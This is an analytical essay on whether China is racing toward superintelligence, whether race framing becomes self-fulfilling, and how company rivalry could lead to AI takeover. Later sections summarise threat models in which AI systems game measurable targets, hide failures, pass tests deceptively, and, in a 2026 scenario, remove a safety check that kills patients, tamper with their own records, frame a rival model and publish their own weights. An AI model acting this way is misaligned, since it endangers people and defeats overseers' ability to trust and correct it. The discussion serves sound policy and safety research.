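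Nine items are enough to show that people in China could write about the scenario and that some of them avoided its politics, but not why they avoided it. The writers may have censored themselves, editors may have stepped in, or officials may have given instructions. The items aren't independent either, because several mistakenly give the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71. Anyone in China could still open the *AI 2027* website without special software. That might mean Beijing didn't yet regard AGI as a sensitive security matter, but the censors may have ignored the website because so few people were reading it.

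### Chinese replies and alternatives

Detailed Chinese replies to the takeover scenarios seem to be rare, apart from comments like those on Zhihu, and no scenario written from a Chinese standpoint has become nearly as well known as *AI 2027*. China specialists have mostly disputed policy papers rather than the scenarios, as ChinAI did with Anthropic's paper.

Chinese institutions do publish on the same subject in another form. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, presents the two countries as major AI powers that should work together. It appeared a month after the two countries' leaders agreed in Beijing to begin a government dialogue on AI. Such an institutional report is likely to stay close to official language, so it is better evidence of how China wants to appear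 than of what its leaders would do if they were two months behind in a race.

Direct conversations may be more informative. In April 2026 three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing the danger of losing control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that they found a basis for structured talks between the two countries. People who agree to such a meeting are probably more worried than most, but they are real counterparts of the safetyists whom *AI 2027* mentions in one sentence.

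## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

The takeover scenarios mostly assume that China's leaders want superintelligence, or will want it once they understand it. Checking this against the real China is difficult because people use "racing" for at least four different claims:

- China competes with the United States in AI.
- The Chinese state is trying to build AGI.
- Chinese companies are trying to build AGI.
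- The Chinese state would try if it came to believe that superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage.

People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. For example, the popularity of Chinese models is good evidence that China is competing in AI but weak evidence of what its leaders want.

### Competing in AI

Hardly anyone doubts that China is competing in AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that China is working on everything from chips and datacentres to models and applications. Developers now download more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face. The best Chinese models are fairly close to the frontier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, puts it at two or three months in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China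 AI Race*.

In Chan's account, China is running several races at once. It wants models that are cheaper to run, more people using them, and AI built into robots, cars and factories. He says that if the competition depended only on compute and AGI, the US would hold the decisive advantage. China's priorities therefore partly reflect its shortage of chips, and they could change if it had more.

China also spends much less than the United States. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the big American cloud companies will spend $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion. This gap suggests that China isn't straining to overtake the United States, though export controls also limit what Chinese companies can buy.

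### What the state is trying to do

Chan says Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve other industries, not to build AGI. Their main programme, AI Plus, promotes AI in manufacturing, healthcare, education, scientific research and government services. Its main targets are adoption rates for AI devices and agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 prioritises robots and other "embodied" AI, semiconductors, and a national network of computing centres.

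Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. Most also thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project. When Chinese models began matching Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption even harder. A government trying to reach AGI first would more likely have had the developers of those models build a bigger one.

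Ó hÉigeartaigh, Loke and Graylin all want more cooperation with China, and their case is stronger if China isn't racing. Chan's view is harder to dismiss for that reason, because he supports export controls on the most advanced chips. The advisers' doubts may also be out of date, because in the past year AI agents broke into Hugging Face and American companies reported that AI was speeding up their own research.

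There is some evidence that China is racing. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Chan himself describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like", and in the five-year plan Beijing promises "extraordinary measures" to break through export controls. A state that wanted to race for AGI in the 2030s would also start with chips. But Chan traces the urgency to American restrictions on Huawei and to the export controls of 2022 and 2023, so Beijing had enough reason to want its own chips even without any interest in AGI.

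A secret AGI project wouldn't appear in a five-year plan. Graylin accepts that American policymakers may have intelligence that the public hasn't seen, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without checks on who is using the chips, Washington can't know what China does with them. The public documents are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear. Beijing's use of scarce chips is stronger evidence, because a secret project would need them as much as an open one.

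### The chips that Beijing kept out

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the new rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make that year. By May the US had cleared ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each. The companies held off buying after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips, and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones.

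Some chips did get through. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200 family in the quarter to 25 October, and that several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. By the think tank's ratio, that stock equals more than two years of Chinese chip production at the 2026 rate.

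The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for the H200. The chips in Hong Kong suggest that there was demand and that Beijing was the obstacle to orders.

A government that expected the race to be over in 2027 would have let those chips in. China's refusal is the best evidence that it wasn't behaving like the China in *AI 2027*, because it meant giving up compute, a sacrifice that publishing a policy document doesn't require. It is weaker evidence about a longer race, since a government that planned to compete for decades might accept slower AI progress in 2026 in return for a chip industry that Washington couldn't cut off.

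Washington soon gave Beijing more reason to worry about that. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through datacentres in other countries. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping even its licensed chips to China. Nvidia gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

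### How much compute does China have?

The AI Futures Project gives its fictional China about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Estimates for the real China vary because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a count of chips by where they ended up, based on customs and production records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts them by owner. A much higher figure from China, given by the engineer Wu Hequan in Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026), covers all kinds of computing.

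| What the estimate counts | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute supplied since 2022, by country | About 10% | 72% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips or rented foreign capacity | Just over 5% | Over 70% (five largest cloud companies) | Epoch AI |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | 15% | About 75% | Epoch AI |
| All computing capacity, September 2026 | 21% | 46% | Global Times |

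Smuggling explains part of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s into China through 2025, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world's total, so the total was roughly 20 million. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would add about three percentage points to China's share, bringing it to between 8% and 9%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because so little is public, so the 12% in *AI 2027* is probably only a little high.

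The absolute amounts are also close. Chinese officials put the country's AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). If they measured it at 16-bit precision, as is usual, that equals about 2.6 million H100s, compared with 3 million in the story. China's share is still small because American compute is growing so fast. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, citing Epoch, puts the US share of compute supplied in the first half of 2026 at 78%, up from 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024.

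*AI 2027* is much less accurate about how concentrated China's compute is. In its summary, China's guarded zone alone has 10% of the world's AI compute, about as much as a top American lab. In reality, China has spread its chips over many sites, including 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Huawei's datacentre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Bigger Chinese sites are coming, including a campus, also in Inner Mongolia, that opened in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

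Chinese officials expect 85% of the country's AI computing to go to running finished models rather than training new ones, which fits the plan to spread AI through the economy. But if the government changed its mind, it could use the same chips to automate AI research, which OpenBrain does largely by running many copies of a finished model.

China can't easily make up the difference at home. Domestic chips had 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as many of these chips as China could supply that year, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. China could therefore replace Nvidia in its own market and still fall further behind in compute.

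### What the companies want

Some Chinese companies say they aim to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Chan acknowledges these statements but thinks the industry as a whole cares more about efficiency and adoption. Talking about AGI also helps a company attract researchers and investors, so it is weak evidence of what the company intends. But sceptics once made the same point about American companies that turned out to be serious about building AGI.

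Most Chinese developers are focused on making money. Graylin reports that Z.ai gets over 60% of its revenue from installing models on business customers' own systems, and that MiniMax gets about 70% from selling access to its models abroad. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Many Chinese developers also give away their model weights. That would be odd if they expected the technology to bring lasting dominance, though a company that is behind has less to lose by sharing.

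Chinese AI developers clearly want more compute. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips despite the export ban. But any ambitious AI company would want those chips, whether or not it was trying to build superintelligence.

A Chinese company could get close to AGI without its government having planned it. According to Graylin, neither Washington nor Beijing knew much about what DeepSeek had invented until January 2025. But getting close to AGI would take far more compute than any Chinese company seems to have, and in 2026 the Chinese government was turning some compute away.

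### Beijing's reply to the calls for a slowdown

Two days after Amodei published his plan to pace frontier AI development, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes him calling for the "open and inclusive development of AI". He was answering a reporter who had linked the proposed slowdown to the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger America, and he neither accepted nor rejected slowing down.

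The next day Guo added that no single country or company could solve the problem and that it needed genuine multilateralism. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* concludes that Beijing objects less to limits on the pace of AI development than to letting American companies write them. That is plausible but generous to Beijing, since none of the statements the article cites includes an offer to slow down.

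Replying to the American charges about distillation, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also said it was ready for constructive talks on AI. It accused the US of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in a magazine that AI had become a new arena for strategic rivalry between great powers. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, relaying the Washington Post, presents this as a response to the slowdown plan. But Chen's article came out the same weekend as Amodei's essay, so Chen had probably written it earlier, and the quoted passage is about American limits on chips. The article is still good evidence that a senior Chinese official sees AI as a contest for power, but not that he is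 thinking about AGI.

We can't infer much about China's aims from these replies, because the chip restrictions in Amodei's plan would annoy its government just as much if it weren't racing as if it were behind and trying to catch up.

### What Chinese rules say about losing control

Chinese officials have written about the danger described in the takeover scenarios. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, lists the risk that AI might gather resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. But the framework is guidance, and it sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

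China has been preparing a general AI law since 2023, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the Chen article, or another recent one by him, also calls for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks".

China's binding rules mainly cover services for the public. Graylin calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world, and notes that the government reviews models before their public release. These rules would do little about a model that a company uses only internally, like Agent-4. China has shown that it can regulate AI companies firmly, but neither China nor the US has shown that it would make a company stop using its best model because of ambiguous test results.

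### If China's leaders came to believe in decisive advantage

According to the Cairo Review's 2025 essay, officials in Beijing know the American idea of a decisive strategic advantage but probably haven't thought through what it implies. The chip programme is the best guide to what they might do if they came to accept this idea. American export controls persuaded them that chips were vital and that others could withhold them. They then had Huawei coordinate a network of factories and toolmakers. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the lithography machine that China isn't allowed to buy, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

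They could probably push AI companies in the same way. Graylin stresses that these companies compete fiercely, but he accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest. The state has already pressed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

A government that believed superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but had only a tenth of the world's compute, would expect to lose a straightforward race. It might try to stop the leader instead. The Cairo Review's essay warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that American developers depend on, if it thought those developers were close to AGI. Beijing might also ask for a deal. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary merges China's AI companies, considers an invasion and offers a treaty, and a real leader in his position could well try all three.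 A drastic response of some kind is easier to predict than a race.

| Claim | How well the evidence supports it in late 2026 | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| China competes in AI | Beyond reasonable doubt | A collapse in Chinese investment or model quality |
| The state is trying to build AGI | Probably false, on fairly good evidence | Beijing admits foreign chips in bulk and sends them to one guarded site; leading researchers stop publishing |
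| Companies are trying to build AGI | Probably true of a few, with limited means | Training runs on an American scale; developers stop releasing their best models |
| The state would race if it believed in decisive advantage | Plausible, but it rests on analogy | How Beijing reacts if American AI clearly takes over AI research; a serious Chinese offer to halt jointly would count against it |

Most of these signs would be ambiguous on their own. Alibaba, for instance, is already debating whether to keep giving its models away, because it wants to earn more from them.

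## Can telling the race story bring the race about?

Critics of the race framing fear that it could push China into racing to build superintelligence, even if China isn't doing so now. American officials who hear that China is racing to AGI might speed up AI development at home. China's leaders might see this, conclude that they are in danger, and speed up too, making the initially false claim true.

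China's reaction in this chain is an example of a *security dilemma*, in which measures one state takes to protect itself look like a threat to another. The second state responds with measures of its own, the first takes these as proof of hostility, and both end up less safe. This can happen even if neither state wants dominance. For example, when Washington restricts chip exports to protect its lead, Beijing can see an attempt to hold China down. If Beijing then invests heavily in its own chips, Washington can take that as a bid to overtake America. AI makes the problem worse because the same model can defend a network or break into one, and because neither side can easily tell what the other's models can do.

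A security dilemma can start even if no one calls the rivalry a race. A chip restriction hurts Chinese companies whatever America's reasons for it. Critics of the race framing therefore need to show that it adds to a rivalry that already exists.

### When a belief can make itself true

Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt shows how telling the race story could bring the race about. If winning alone is worth 8 to a state and both states holding back is worth 10, the state should hold back as long as it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. A government that puts this chance at 40% holds back. If a persuasive story lowers its estimate to 30%, it races, even though the rival has done nothing, and the rival then races in response.

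In a prisoner's dilemma, stories about the rival's intentions make no difference, because each state races anyway. But a story that exaggerates the prize for winning could turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Takeover scenarios could push a government toward racing or away from it. Readers of *AI 2027* learn to expect a Chinese competitor, which is a reason to race. They also learn that the winner may lose control of its AI, which would make winning worth much less. Aschenbrenner's essays put more emphasis on the competitor and less on the loss of control. An official who reads *AI 2027* mainly for the geopolitics could come away with a similar view.

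### How the argument developed

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. The dangers they considered included developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. But they also wrote that the talk of a race reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's ambitious goals for global leadership in AI.

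A year later, in slides for the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that a race to AGI could emerge once AGI seemed imminent and people thought there might be room for only one winner. One of his points was "Beliefs matter".

His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) makes the bolder claim, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case in one passage, arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The claim is only about a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance, so China's success with ordinary AI products doesn't refute it.

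Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. The process can sustain itself, they argue, because each round of investment looks like new evidence that the race is real. They also say the framing gives AI companies a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. That neglect could make an AI takeover more likely even if China never reacted to the framing and no race followed.

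By June 2026, people well outside AI safety research were making this argument. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) describes a Cambridge collection, with essays by the historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono, that challenges the idea of AI as a zero-sum competition. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think this framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

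### Who promoted the framing in Washington?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces how companies and investors used the Chinese threat. The table gives some of its examples.

| Date | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
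| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Its companies would pull ahead if the US restricted innovation | Room to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | A California bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of SB 1047, which required safety tests before release |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan to win the race |
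| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on the government's AI plan | More than 30 mentions | Faster datacentre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

The speakers clearly stood to gain. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI firms. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US. Altman's pitch is probably the best evidence of insincerity. One intelligence official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

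But people with an interest in a claim often believe it too, and Transformer accepts that some of these people have legitimate concerns. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a reason to promote his forecast, but someone who believed the forecast would also invest in it.

The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote with Transformer's editor and others, so it isn't independent support for *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, funded some of the research groups that shaped President Biden's approach to China. That part of the account seems more trustworthy because it reflects badly on the funder.

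The article is more convincing about motives than about effects. Under Biden, officials used the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Under Trump, David Sacks has used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible, so that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about chip exports along similar lines, and both say they want America to win. Because the framing can support either policy, it can't explain why a government chose one over the other. It may still have ruled out an American slowdown, which both sides would count as losing.

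California's governor vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it applied only to the largest models, so the bill's failure isn't evidence that the warnings about China worked.

### Replies to the charge

Defenders of *AI 2027* can reply that warning of a race isn't the same as recommending one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose racing and have no reason to be generous to a text that encourages it, write in *Against racing to AGI* that the scenario predicts the race but doesn't endorse it. The scenario's wording also supports this reading. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses the scenario as speculative science fiction, but it quotes a line in which officials must keep developing AI, "in their eyes", or lose to China. The phrase "in their eyes" attributes that belief to the characters. In the scenario, China also repeatedly asks for a halt, and in July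 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* as its plan for ending the race.

This is a good defence of the writers' intentions, but a scenario can be self-fulfilling even if its writers don't want it to come true. For 15 months, readers of *AI 2027* had a vivid account of the race without the detailed plan for ending it. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that warnings of imminent AGI have backfired. But a warning can also prevent what it predicts, and keeping quiet about a race that was really coming would leave everyone less prepared. The critics' argument is therefore a reason to write scenarios carefully, with the dangers of winning as prominent as the dangers of losing, rather than to stop writing them.

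Another reply is that the US and China would be rivals in AI whatever anyone wrote. The critics largely accept this. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that competition is inevitable for now, but they object to the idea that it is a winner-takes-all contest for AGI. That idea matters a great deal in *AI 2027*, because a committee would find it much easier to pause if it thought it risked losing only some market share.

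Gwern responded differently to Lovely's charge that China hawks were manufacturing an AI arms race. In the comment that Obsolete reprinted, he agreed that China isn't racing and cited Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had been talking to investors, officials and researchers there. Hsu reported no interest in an AI arms race, partly because people were confident that China could copy any important breakthrough within a few years and make more money from it.

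Gwern then supposes that America races anyway and gets AGI first. He imagines Xi Jinping realising his mistake, declaring a national emergency and building Chinese AGI within a year. In this version, America's success provokes China, and it would be much harder to dismiss than a newspaper advertisement or a scenario. If Hsu was right about the mood in China, seven years of American talk about a race had frightened hardly anyone there.

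### Did a scenario change what any government did?

Showing that a takeover scenario changed a government's conduct would require unusually direct evidence. This would include internal documents or testimony in which officials gave the scenario as a reason, and a policy change that came soon after the scenario rather than soon after a chip restriction, a jump in AI revenue or a Chinese breakthrough. The evidence would be stronger if the new policy had features that only a reader of such scenarios would be likely to suggest, such as a rule that takes effect once AI does most AI research.

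*AI 2027* appeared too late to have started the race framing. By April 2025 the US had been restricting advanced chips for two and a half years, the congressional commission had called for its Manhattan Project, and DeepSeek had released R1. According to Transformer, Axios had also reported that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China.

The White House published its AI Action Plan three months after *AI 2027*, but the plan mostly called for less regulation, more datacentres and wider use of American technology, which the companies had already been asking for. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The government later agreed to sell China H200 chips, whereas the government in the scenario tightens its chip controls. Rendall and colleagues take such sales as a sign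 that America hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

Vice President JD Vance is the most promising case, because he has read *AI 2027*. Arbel and Tokson quote his concern that if America paused for safety, "we could find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." But he could have got this idea from many other people. He used to work for one of Peter Thiel's venture capital firms, and fear of China was common among the investors around Thiel.

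Even an official who cited a scenario might only be using it to defend a decision he had already made. Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. R1 came out on the day Trump revoked the order, so it can hardly have been the reason.

There is somewhat better evidence that the ideas behind takeover scenarios influenced policy. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the 2022 chip controls to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If those ideas helped produce the controls, chip policy is part of the same causal chain rather than a separate explanation for China's behaviour. The timing fits poorly, though, because by Transformer's account leading officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out, a month after the controls.

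The race argument had a visible effect in May 2026, when the White House called off Trump's signing of an executive order about three hours before the ceremony. The order would have set up voluntary government reviews of new AI models. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reports that concern about models such as Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the order. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

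*Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) names Sacks and Zuckerberg as key lobbyists against the order. But Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that technology companies had broadly supported testing, so the delay wasn't simply a victory for the industry. Axios' headline also suggests that people who feared a takeover and people who feared China were on opposite sides. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the White House released a version of the order only 12 days later, on 2 June.

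There is much better evidence that American chip restrictions affect China's behaviour than that American stories about a race do. Chan traces the urgency of China's chip programme to the restrictions. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American controls drive China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. By contrast, few people in China seem to have read *AI 2027*, and nine years after Altman's pitch the Chinese state is probably still not trying to build AGI.

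There is one sign that American language about the race matters in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark about a government document, but it suggests that race framing can weaken advocates of caution in China even if it doesn't persuade the government to race.

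## Could rivalry between companies alone lead to the same outcome?

Some critics of the race framing argue that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If they are right, removing China from the story might not make anyone safer. Several researchers have described how ordinary competition could leave AI systems in control without a foreign enemy or a decision like the vote on Agent-4.

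### Targets that stop meaning anything

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes, but not the crimes it prevents. Machine learning works by trial and error, which needs a score, so it will get very good at lowering the number of reported crimes.

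An AI given the job of reducing complaints helps at first, but then finds that it can hide police failures or suppress the complaints. Officials notice and forbid this, and for a while such fixes work. As the systems grow more complicated, people hand the job of fixing them to AI as well, which pursues a measurable target of its own. Eventually, AI systems pursuing their targets work against any large reform. Because people are still getting richer, most of them may never agree that something has gone wrong.

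Christiano's post then describes a scenario closer to a takeover. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an AI that wants influence for its own purposes will score well because doing so gets it more influence. Testing for good behaviour may only select for AIs that are good at passing tests. These AIs stay useful and harmless until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Christiano expects that failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

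Competition helps explain why nobody stops, but not why the AI is dangerous, since a company with no competitors could also train its AI on a bad target. Christiano expects that states that slow down will "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", so rivalry between countries still plays a part. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave another reason why nobody stops. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world is an AI that doesn't want to go back.

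### Companies without people

Competition does much more of the work in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch, also an AI safety researcher, tells the story of a "production web":

1. Technology companies sell software that does the work of managers. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so almost all of them do.
2. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until they need nothing from anyone else.
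3. They replace their remaining staff, with generous payoffs, and stop using banks because banks are too slow. Regulators lose the paper trail.
4. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can persuade a court that consumers are suffering.
5. People eventually realise that the companies aren't serving them. By then the factories are too well defended, and too necessary, to shut down.
6. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

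Critch then varies the story so that in one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate too. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever takes the next step, so making one company safe, or closing it, may achieve little.

One objection is that a company with well-aligned AI could automate just as fully and trade just as efficiently, and it's hard to see why it would kill its own shareholders. The companies in Critch's story kill theirs because training has given them opaque objectives that only roughly match what their owners wanted. His story therefore depends on misaligned AI as much as *AI 2027* does. Competition makes misalignment more likely because companies that take time to check for it fall behind. Competition could also do harm with aligned AI if each company slightly overused a shared resource and its own shareholders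 bore only a fraction of the damage. But pollution already works this way, and governments sometimes control it.

### When nobody needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough. On its account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and shop, but also because companies and states need them. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

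In their account, companies that insist on human oversight lose to companies that let AI decide. Workers lose their wages, and with them their influence as customers. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them, as in some oil states now. AI also replaces the soldiers and police officers who might have refused an order. People could ask the state to share the wealth, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Meanwhile, the richest companies use their money to shape laws and public opinion.

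Rivalry between companies alone could lead to an AI takeover without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues list geopolitical competition among the reasons states would hand defence and economic planning to AI. But that competition need not be between the US and China, and the pressure on companies would exist even without rivalry between states.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He finds that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes plenty of feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. He thinks people's expectations of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the AI arrives.

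The events of 2026 partly support Jedlička. Within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, AI employees and then company heads were publicly asking for ways to slow down. But they were reacting to a dramatic incident, and a slow loss of wages and influence might not produce one. Jedlička's criticism also applies less well to the two older stories. Christiano expects popular movements for reform but thinks they will be badly aimed. In a faster version of Critch's story, automated organisations give homeowners free cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation.

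### Three American companies, a month apart

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is about rapid progress at a few leading developers. It keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind. It also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*, so the extra companies don't account for every difference between the stories.

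Early in 2027 OpenBrain adopts "neuralese", which lets a model think in internal numbers instead of readable text. This makes the model more capable and its reasoning harder to check. NeuroMorph quickly does the same. Elaris holds back because its reputation depends on reliability, and it falls behind until NeuroMorph's research helps it use the method more safely.

The companies also race to sell their models. Some executives want more time to fix them, but others win the argument by saying the companies need the revenue to pay for energy and compute. A hospital network then asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses its drugs. The model removes a safety check to save time, knowing that this could cause overdoses, and four intensive-care patients die.

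NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Its next model seems better behaved, though the company can't rule out that it is only misbehaving more subtly. NeuroMorph uses it internally anyway, because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. They still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

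By then Chinese hackers have their copy. Next, Agent-4 publishes its weights online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response.

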